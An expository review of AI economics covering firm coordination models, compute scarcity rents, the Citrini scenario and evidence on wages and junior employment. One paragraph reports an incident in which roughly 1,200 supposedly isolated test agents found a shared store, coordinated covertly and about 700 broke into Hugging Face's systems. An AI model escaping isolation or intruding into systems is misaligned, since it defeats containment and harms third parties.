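Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) matches the average person tested alone. It displaces no one in this model, because teams of coders and writers are far more competent than any one person. Supercompetent AI beats everyone at coding and writing but coordinates no better than the average person. Supercooperative AI has coordination above one but doesn't beat the best people at their tasks. Superintelligence beats everyone at both tasks and has coordination above one.

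The wages are measured in multiples of the cost of one AI copy, and they fall largely because AI makes the firms' product cheaper. In every row, a specialist's wage buys between 13.8 and 14.4 units of that product. Specialists lose purchasing power only over other goods, whose prices are fixed in the example.

With supercompetent AI, coordinators earn more than specialists. A coordinator does a twelfth of an AI copy's task work, worth 0.08, and improves the coordination of a firm of about seven AI copies, worth another 0.39. Once AI coordinates better than people, the 0.39 disappears and about half the coordinators lose their jobs.

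Above the threshold, a single AI firm takes over the large market, since its cost per unit keeps falling as it grows. Imas and colleagues prove this for any technology whose output eventually grows faster than firm size, but only as the market grows without limit. In an ordinary market, the outcome depends on how far coordination is above one. To halve its cost per unit, a firm would have to increase its output about two-million-fold at 1.05, but only about sixfold at 1.60. Imas and colleagues also expect regulation, capacity limits and competition between AI suppliers to prevent such a takeover in practice.

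### Gradual and sudden job losses

Employment can fall smoothly or all at once as AI improves. To show this, Imas and colleagues raise people's income outside the firms from 0.25 to 1 and follow two paths:

- **People and AI in the same firm.** AI coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm in the niche market employs 4.6 specialists at the start, 2.4 when AI skills reach 3.15 and none at about 3.3.
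- **People and AI in separate firms.** AI task skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human-only firms, and specialist employment falls from twelve to zero.

If a mixed workforce produces more for its cost than an all-human or all-AI one, firms adjust the mix gradually. If mixing is worse, the industry switches from all-human to all-AI firms when the all-AI firms become cheaper. In that case, employment shows no sign of the switch beforehand, although the wage falls from 1.14 to 1. The switch also happens well below the coordination threshold of one.

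The drop to zero depends on the assumption that all specialists would leave at the same wage. If some had better alternatives than others, specialists would leave one by one as the wage fell.

### How reorganisation can raise wages

A firm that uses AI will pay a person as much as hiring them saves on AI copies. When AI improves and the firm stays the same, each person replaces fewer copies, so pay tends to fall. Better AI coordination also makes larger firms worthwhile, and coordination is worth more in a larger firm. Raising average coordination by 0.01 adds about 2% to the output of a firm of six and 4.6% to that of a firm of 100.

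The formula shows how this reorganisation effect can outweigh the direct one. Suppose a firm consists almost entirely of AI copies with task skills of 12 and is considering hiring a person with task skills of 1 and coordination of 1.5. The table gives the most the firm would pay that person.

| AI coordination | Best firm size | Pay if the firm stays at 7.75 | Pay if the firm grows to its best size |
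|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.75 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.24 | 2.04 |

The reversal requires an exceptionally good coordinator. With a coordination of 0.97, as in the main example, a coordinator's pay falls from 0.45 to 0.15 even as the firm grows. Imas and colleagues' simulation, in which a coordinator's wage rises before it falls, also uses a coordination of 1.5. That is hard to reconcile with their argument that limited attention keeps coordination in human teams below 1.

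Other results also depend on the formulas. Competence leaves the best firm size unchanged only because it multiplies output equally at every size. If more competent workers also needed less supervision, competence would make firms larger. The wages in the four regimes come from numerical searches, and Imas and colleagues call their output formula "a little 'ad hoc'". The general proofs support only the weaker claims that better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile and that coordination above one favours very large firms in very large markets.

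### Firms as hierarchies of knowledge

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models who does what inside a firm, which Imas and colleagues do not. It uses a theory that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a person with knowledge z can solve a fraction z of them. Workers pass the problems they can't solve to a more knowledgeable solver, who spends time h on each request. One solver can therefore support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers with knowledge z.

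If h is 0.5 and the workers' knowledge is 0.6, a solver can support five of them. If the solver's knowledge is 0.9, the six people together solve 4.5 problems, compared with 3.9 if each worked alone.

AI adds any number of agents with the same knowledge, which can act as workers or solvers or work alone. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful, so an agent costs only what it would produce alone. "Basic" AI knows as much as people who were workers before it arrived, and "advanced" AI as much as people who were solvers. Solving the model for h = 0.5, with knowledge spread evenly across people, gives these wages:

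| Person's knowledge | No AI | Basic AI (0.425) | Advanced AI (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Basic AI competes with workers, and the best solvers switch from helping human workers to helping AI agents, so the least knowledgeable people get help from weaker solvers. Advanced AI gives the least knowledgeable people a cheap solver, but it lowers the pay of human solvers who are only slightly more knowledgeable than the AI. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases.

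If AI can only give advice, it helps the least knowledgeable workers most because it doesn't compete for their work, but total output is lower than if AI could also do the work itself. Ide and Talamàs suggest that this difference explains why some studies find that AI tools help weaker workers most, while others find that AI replaces less skilled workers.

The results depend on there being more work than people and machines can do. Ide and Talamàs find that if AI could do all of the work, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed.

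The two models differ most in what happens to the people at the top of the firm. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI always leaves some problems unsolved and asking for help takes as much time as before, so the best solvers stay scarce. In Imas and colleagues' model, AI can get better at coordination, and if it does, human coordinators lose their advantage.

Ide and Talamàs later allowed for two kinds of knowledge in *The Turing Valley* (2024), where a person and an AI can together solve problems that neither could solve alone. This resembles the gain from pairing coders with writers.

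### How well AI agents work together

Evidence suggests that AI agents are well below the coordination threshold. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 475* that the philosopher Toby Ord found that using ten times as many agents achieves about as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Imas and colleagues interpret this as a coordination value between 0.48 and 0.68, which in their example would make the best firm size between two and five copies. This range is below the 0.78 they assign to minimal AGI, so current AI does not yet reach the first of their four regimes on coordination.

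Ord's figures leave out the value of speed. A team of four agents used about twice as many tokens as a single agent to get the same result, but could in theory finish in half the time. A firm in a hurry might therefore use a larger team than the formula recommends.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates that eight language models debating an answer achieve only 1.02 times as much as one model on hard exam questions and 1.31 times as much on hard arithmetic. The loss per member is steeper than in rope-pulling experiments published in 1913, in which eight people pulled nearly four times as hard as one. But models in a debate all work on the same question, so they have little work to divide among themselves.

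Teams also do worse when there is work to divide. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by several robots or other agents acting in a physical setting, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and Namchittai (2026) gave five leading models 77 scenarios across four settings in which agents shared something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In all four settings, teams with one agent per user did worse than a single agent serving everyone, and in two of them the teams' performance collapsed when they had no way to communicate. Some of that gap comes from users wanting different things, which would matter less for copies of one model working for one firm.

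The model's single number for coordination may hide large differences between tasks. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that agents could hand work to each other more easily than they could act at the same time. Firms that mostly pass work along could therefore use large AI teams sooner than firms whose workers must act at the same time.

A security incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to define good coordination. In a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and used it to exchange 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure, because the agents acted on false beliefs instead of doing their tasks. Clark cites it as evidence that agents can achieve more together than separately.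 Both can be right, because the agents cooperated well but on something no firm would have paid for.

Mollick (2026) previously expected that people would have to design agent teams as carefully as companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, he now thinks that AI can learn to organise the work itself. He bases this judgement on using the tools, and it concerns who designs a team more than how output grows with team size.

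Teams of agents could also become more useful without coordinating any better. A single agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Ord guessed in a forum comment that the returns to giving it more tokens diminish faster beyond that limit. On very long tasks, adding agents might then work about as well as giving one agent more tokens.

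## Computing power and who profits from scarcity

Every agent that a firm adds to a team uses computing power, as does every retry and automated check. Cheaper intelligence therefore raises demand for compute, and for the chips, memory, electricity and land that data centres need. These inputs will earn their owners high returns for as long as AI spreads, as many investors expect, only if nobody can quickly supply more of them.

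### Demand and supply elasticity

A scarcity rent is the part of an input's income that exceeds what its owners need in order to supply it. The size of the rent depends on the elasticity of supply, κ, which is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. Suppose buyers of an input want 50% more of it at any given price. If the elasticity of demand is ε, the new price, as a multiple of the old one, is

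P = 1.5^(1/(ε + κ)).

With ε at 1, buyers end up spending 50% more whatever the elasticity of supply. What they get for the money differs a great deal:

| Supply elasticity κ | Rise in price | Rise in quantity | Rent as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none | 100% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 7% | 83% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| 5 | 7% | 40% | 17% |

Complements are hard to replace, so demand for them tends to be inelastic. If the demand elasticity ε is 0.5 instead of 1, the price rises by 78% when the supply elasticity κ is 0.2, but by only 8% when κ is 5. An input that nobody can do without still earns little rent if suppliers can easily make more of it.

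Supply also becomes more elastic over time. No firm can add a chip factory or a power line within a month, but many can within a few years, and high prices give them the money and the incentive to build. Most scarcity rents therefore fund new capacity, which eventually eliminates those rents.

Compute is unusual because its supply and demand are both growing so fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. (In October 2026, Epoch estimated that newly sold capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year.) If capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year and ε is 1, the price of compute rises by 21% when demand quadruples. It falls by 39% when demand only doubles, so owners of compute can lose their rent even while demand is growing fast.

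### Chips, memory, electricity and sites

A data centre needs chips, memory, electricity and a site in nearly fixed proportions, so the scarcest of them limits how much compute it can supply. In a hypothetical market, each unit of compute takes one unit each of chips, memory and electricity, which together cost $60 to produce. Customers spend $10,000 a day on compute whatever its price. At first there are enough chips for 120 units, enough memory for 110 and enough electricity for 100.

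| Supply | Units of compute | Price per unit | Daily rent | Who earns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | $100 | $4,000 | electricity suppliers |
| Electricity rises to 130 | 110 | $91 | $3,400 | memory makers |
| Memory then rises to 150 | 120 | $83 | $2,800 | chip makers |

All three inputs are complements of AI throughout, but only one earns a rent at a time. When the supply of that input expands, its rent shrinks and the suppliers of another input begin to earn one. An investor who bought shares in electricity companies at the start would have been right about AI but still lost the rent when the new power stations opened.

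Market power can make profits last longer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that Nvidia has a huge share of the AI chip market. A sole supplier facing a demand elasticity of 2 maximizes its profit by charging twice its production cost, even if it could make as many chips as anyone wanted. How long that profit lasts depends on how soon rivals can offer comparable chips, not on how long a factory takes to build.

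The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) put AI capital spending at $650 billion in February 2026, about 2% of US output. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion between them that year, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Citadel also counted roughly 2,800 planned data centres in the US and found that the prices of AI-adjacent commodities had risen by 65% since January 2023. Prices would be expected to rise if the supply of materials lagged behind demand, although many other things affect commodity prices.

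Sites are the input that money alone may not expand. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. That $85 billion is about an eighth of what companies were spending on AI in a single year. So far, opposition has probably done more to shift rent towards places that already have permission to build and a power supply than to limit the industry.

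### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's accounts show that a shortage of compute is expensive for buyers. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

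The gap between the two prices suggests that sellers and buyers expect the shortage to ease. If they expected it to last, sellers would have little reason to offer a lower price for the years ahead. But part of the gap compensates customers who sign for several years for taking on risk that the seller would otherwise bear.

Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) puts the cost of short-term compute at $5 billion and reports that compute and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58% of quarterly revenue. That spending grew from about $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion, an increase equal to roughly four-fifths of the quarter's extra revenue. If short-term compute cost 13% more than long-term compute, the premium on the $5 billion would equal the whole operating loss.

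Besides compute, another cause was a $2 billion non-cash charge that Anthropic took for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without it, the company would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted operating margin, which leaves out donations and pay in shares, is a better guide to the cost of compute, and it fell from 19% to 15%.

Anthropic could not pass the cost on to its customers. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. AI companies compete with one another for both customers and chips, so a shortage of compute can enrich the companies that supply it at the AI companies' expense.

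Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, to avoid relying on the short-term market. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Long contracts protect Anthropic if compute stays scarce. If supply catches up with demand and the market price halves, Anthropic will keep paying the old price, twice what a rival that waited would pay.

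### Whether compute limits AI research

AI companies also need compute for research, and some of them expect AI systems to do most of that research soon. If they can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but have no more compute for experiments, progress might speed up enormously or hardly at all. Whitfill and Wu modelled the improvement of algorithms as

improvement per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

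A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, and L is research labour, human or AI. θ is a constant, φ measures whether earlier advances make later ones easier or harder, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. F is a production function with elasticity of substitution σ.

If σ is below one, fixed compute caps F, so progress can explode only if φ is above one. In that case, even a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above one, progress can explode as long as φ + λ is above one, which they consider possible.

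If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays fixed, multiplying research labour by a thousand raises effective research effort about 330-fold when σ is 2.58, but by only 8% when σ is 0.1.

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ are close to those two values. They assumed that a lab chooses the cheapest mix of compute and people, which implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. They fitted this equation to 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and got a σ of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs had moved a growing share of their spending to it, as they would if the two were gross substitutes.

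They then measured research compute by the number of experiments it could run, reasoning that a lab must test its ideas on models nearly as large as its best one. The largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so by this measure the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as firms do when two inputs are gross complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

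The same spending record therefore supports either answer, depending on whether research compute is measured in calculations or in tests on near-frontier models. The experiments version also has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute in every lab and every year. That assumption makes the number of experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the regression explains only how many people the labs employed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, which suggests how uncertain the ratio is.

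Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive and take a different route. They ask whether better AI speeds up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself with no growth in staff or compute. In their model, it does if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They measure capability on Epoch's index and estimate the last term at 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

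They estimate that the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be 4% a point.

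The comparison is sensitive to the return to research, though. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve, so an average over the past two years may understate it.

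A shortage of compute could stop the acceleration even after it passes the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for models at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new algorithms work only on ever larger models, AI researchers could keep finding them, but models might not get much better without more compute. But the labs may have found this kind of algorithm because they expected compute to keep growing. With less compute, they would have had a reason to look for other kinds.

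A high σ would not necessarily leave the owners of compute worse off, because AI systems that do research also need compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Spending on goods in fixed supply

People who get cheap intelligence may spend what they save on things that nobody can copy, such as land in a good location. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, finds that this happens only under a particular condition. In the model, people own M units of a general resource, which they can consume directly or turn into an automated good. Making one unit of the automated good takes q units of the resource, and automation lowers q. There is also a good in fixed supply, such as land, whose total rent is

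rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX).

X is the quantity of the automated good, and β and γ measure how much people value land and direct consumption. People split what they don't spend on the automated good between land and direct consumption in the ratio β to γ, so the rent on land rises only if total spending on the automated good, qX, falls.

Suppose M is 100, β equals γ, and people spend 40 on the automated good, so the rent on land is 60. Now suppose the cost of the automated good falls to a tenth of what it was.

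| Purchases of the automated good | Spending on it | Rent on land |
|---|---|---|
| rise 4-fold | 16 | 84 |
| rise 10-fold | 40 | 60 |
| rise 20-fold | 80 | 20 |

The rows correspond to demand elasticities of 0.6, 1 and 1.3. Rough estimates of the elasticity for AI tokens in 2026 ranged from 1.0 to 2.2, so in this model cheap AI would so far have left land rents unchanged or lowered them. Rents would rise later, once people had nearly all the AI output they wanted and their spending on it began to fall.

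Song also shows that a fixed stock of compute need not earn a lasting rent. Suppose compute and other resources matter equally in production, and people want only a certain amount of the automated good. Each doubling of productivity then cuts the rent on compute by three-quarters, because meeting the same demand takes less compute. The rent lasts if output has a hard limit, such as the number of answers data centres can produce in a day, and people want more than the limit allows. In Song's simulations, rent on the fixed stock fell from 64 to almost nothing, while rent under the hard limit rose from 446 to 607.

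Who benefits from a rise in land rents depends on who owns the land, and equal ownership does not always mean equal access. Suppose people value land and direct consumption equally. A person with 70% of the non-land purchasing power and 30% of the land gets half of the land's services. If a reform divides the land equally, that person's share rises to 60%, because other people's larger landholdings had been offsetting their lower purchasing power.

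Song's results come from theory and simulation. In the model, making the automated good uses no land or other fixed good, but real AI needs data-centre sites and electricity. Demand for AI could therefore raise rents beside power stations while lowering them elsewhere.

### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which introduced investors to the argument about scarcity through fiction. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini Research called it a scenario, not a prediction.

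In the scenario, human intelligence has always earned a premium because it was scarce, and AI ends the scarcity. Firms replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. One firm cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million while its AI budget rises from $5 million to $20 million. The workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts other firms and leads them to cut jobs too. Software companies that charge per user lose revenue because their customers employ fewer people and can build their own tools. Some default on their debts, and the losses spread to insurers and then threaten mortgages. Chip makers and data centre owners continue to prosper. Citrini Research calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches consumers.

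Share prices fell the next day. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) reports that IBM lost about 13% on 23 February. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip might be the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. One day of falling prices is weak evidence about whether the scenario is right, since investors may have sold only because they feared that others would.

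In theory, investors have reason to treat software and chips differently, because AI replaces some software and needs chips to run. But a share price reflects profits over many years, so the value of a chip maker's scarcity rent depends on how long the shortage lasts. At a discount rate of 10%, a rent of $10 billion a year is worth about $25 billion if it lasts three years and $85 billion if it lasts twenty.

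Economists objected most strongly to Ghost GDP. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, pointed out that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of someone's income. If workers lose income, the owners of capital gain it. They either spend it or save it, and their savings fund investment. When a software company loses revenue because its product has become cheap, its customers have that much more to spend on other things.

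The prices in Citrini Research's own scenario support Albrecht here. An AI agent that costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, does the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year. The suppliers of AI can earn at most $2,400 a year from that replacement. The other $177,600 goes to the employer as profit or to its customers as lower prices, so the owners of compute cannot be the main winners, contrary to the scenario.

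In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen also asked whether machines would really be the scarce factor. He thought this might be hard to know in advance, and sketched one simple scenario in which regions with energy and data centres become much wealthier and people may not move there quickly enough.

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities argued that rising compute prices would slow the spiral. Replacing office workers would take far more compute than firms now use, which would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of compute supply, κ. Suppose a task costs $5 in compute and $30 in wages, and the demand elasticity for compute is 1. The price of compute must rise sixfold before the worker is as cheap. That takes a ninefold rise in demand if κ is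 0.2, but a rise of about 47,000-fold if κ is 5. Higher compute prices could therefore slow automation for a year or two, but the effect weakens as firms build more data centres and as each task takes less compute.

### Whether demand could still collapse

The accounting argument refutes Ghost GDP but does not rule out a recession. Output still equals income in a slump, but both are lower, and in Citrini Research's scenario output falls by early 2027. The remaining question is whether the people who gain the income will spend or invest enough of it to prevent a recession.

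Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, built a model to answer it. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital spend 20 cents, because owners already have most of what they want. If firms produce only what people buy and nobody invests, output is

Y = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income spent).

At first, workers receive 60% of income, so people spend 62% of any extra income. With baseline spending of 38, output is 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5%, so people spend only 23.5% of any extra income. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending to 40, but output falls to 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

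In Citrini Research's milder scenario, the labour share falls from 56% in 2024 to 46%. At Imas's spending rates, that shift of a tenth of all income from workers to owners cuts spending by 7% of output. If nothing replaced that spending, output would fall by about 15%. Albrecht argues that investment in data centres absorbs the savings, but AI capital spending was about 2% of US output in early 2026 and is not much higher in the scenario, at $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Other investment, government spending or purchases by the owners would have to fill most of the gap.

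Interest rates usually help to fill it, because they fall when people want to save more, which makes borrowing to invest cheaper. In Imas's longer-run version of the model, demand collapses only if rates cannot fall far enough. Cowen thinks the Federal Reserve could still raise spending in such an economy. He also expects AI to create new things people will want to buy, which would raise the 20 cents that owners spend.

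Imas concludes that AI is unlikely to make the economy shrink, because the labour share would have to fall a long way and governments would probably respond first. Weak demand could still keep growth near the low end of forecasts. Capital Economics, a consultancy, warns more specifically that a few technology firms could earn excess profits and save them. In 2026, the largest technology companies were instead spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Anthropic was committing to spend many times its annual revenue.

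Workers could also fall behind without a collapse in demand. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades around 1800 when Britain's output per person grew while wages stagnated. Demand held up because factory owners reinvested their profits, but the gains took a long time to reach workers.

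## What has happened to wages and employment

British wages lagged behind output for decades during the Engels' pause. Economists who want to know whether AI is having a similar effect have about four years of data, starting with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The bottleneck account makes three predictions for those years:

- Pay rises for people who do the tasks that limit output.
- Pay falls for people whose tasks machines take over.
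- Total employment changes much less than measures of AI exposure suggest, because workers move to the remaining tasks and customers buy more as prices fall.

The bottleneck account would be weaker if experienced staff in exposed jobs lost as much pay as juniors, because there would then be little evidence that AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. It would also be weaker if employment fell in proportion to exposure, which would suggest that tasks are separate rather than complementary. The account is harder to refute with pay data alone because it doesn't identify in advance which tasks are the bottlenecks. Finding no effect is also weak evidence until firms use AI for a large share of their work.

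### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to language models, using a measure from Eloundou and colleagues.

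| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three less exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of other young workers (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

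A gap of this size barely affects total employment. The exposed occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so the shortfall of 21 percentage points is about 12% of that age group's jobs. The group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most 1.2% of all jobs.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Separations, which include resignations and layoffs, fell among young workers in both the most and the least exposed jobs, and fell at least as much in the most exposed.

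Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those in which they work with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of automating use. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above 40. Collaborative use was associated with employment growth about 2 points faster for workers over 40. The bottleneck account predicts this age pattern if juniors do the tasks that AI can take over and experienced staff do the rest.

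### Other explanations for weak junior hiring

Fortune (2026) listed the main objections to the first version of the study. Google economists blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. Others blamed overhiring by technology firms, remote work or the pandemic. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo pointed to a labour market in which firms hire and dismiss few people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other respects. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, for firms with records since 2018.

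| Factor held constant | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 (not statistically significant) |

The interest-rate result is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity measure comes from earlier rate changes that mostly affected goods-producing industries. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment. The ADP results change little when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, which is evidence against overhiring in the technology industry as the main cause.

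Education is the hardest factor to interpret. Graduates who missed much of their schooling in the pandemic may be less attractive to employers, and exposed occupations hire many graduates. In that case the 9-point estimate, which holds education constant, is better. But AI may also be best at what colleges teach, such as formal and documented knowledge. Holding education constant would then remove part of AI's effect, and 18 points would be closer to the truth. Exposed young workers also fell behind in occupations that employ few graduates, so poorer schooling can't explain the whole gap.

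Slok's explanation accounts for part of the age pattern. If workers enter the 22–25 group at 22 and leave it at 26, and firms hire a fifth fewer of them every year, the group shrinks by a fifth in four years. In an older group where a tenth of workers leave each year, the same cut in hiring lowers employment by only 7% over four years. A general hiring slowdown would therefore hurt young people most, and it could hurt those in exposed jobs more because many of them start work only after college. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21, and in jobs that don't require a degree.

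Employment in exposed occupations was also diverging from other employment before ChatGPT. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. Their relative decline continued for more than three years after that, to about 17 points below the 2018–19 level. If firms had only been correcting their pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped in November 2022.

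Between 2022 and 2024, the shortfall was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and a larger share of the workers in its sample are in exposed occupations than in the country as a whole. The Census working paper's result is closer to ADP's, although it measures the exposure of industries and states instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release.

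In the Census data, hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. This timing weakens the case that AI caused the drop. Some firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation, or something else may have reduced hiring at the same time.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If firms replace juniors with AI, the firms that adopted it should have cut junior employment the most. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests this in Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark then linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

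Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others, even when the employer also provided tools and training. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the two economists could rule out average effects larger than 2% on chatbot users' earnings or recorded hours. The result was the same for daily users.

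Most of the change was in how people spent their time. Among chatbot users, 85% moved the time they saved to other tasks, which is consistent with the focus mechanism in O-ring models. At workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', though they might have moved up anyway.

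These results are good evidence that chatbots had not displaced many workers at the firms that used them by the end of 2024. They don't cover the AI agents that came later, and they miss effects that reach all firms. An accountant's pay depends on the whole market for accountants, so cheaper bookkeeping could lower it even at a firm that has never bought an AI tool. Comparing adopters with other firms would then show no difference.

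### Starting pay

American wages have fallen in exposed occupations relative to others, according to *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026). The paper covers industries such as finance, information and professional services, using an official survey and data from Revelio, which compiles online career profiles and job advertisements. The table compares an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

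| Measure of pay after inflation | Relative change since ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, official survey, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Wages in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wages, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting wages, junior positions | −7.5% |
| Starting wages, mid-level positions | −3.2% |
| Starting wages, senior positions | no clear change |

There was no clear change in employment. Starting wages fell more overall than at any single level, so part of the overall fall may come from changes in which levels firms hired at.

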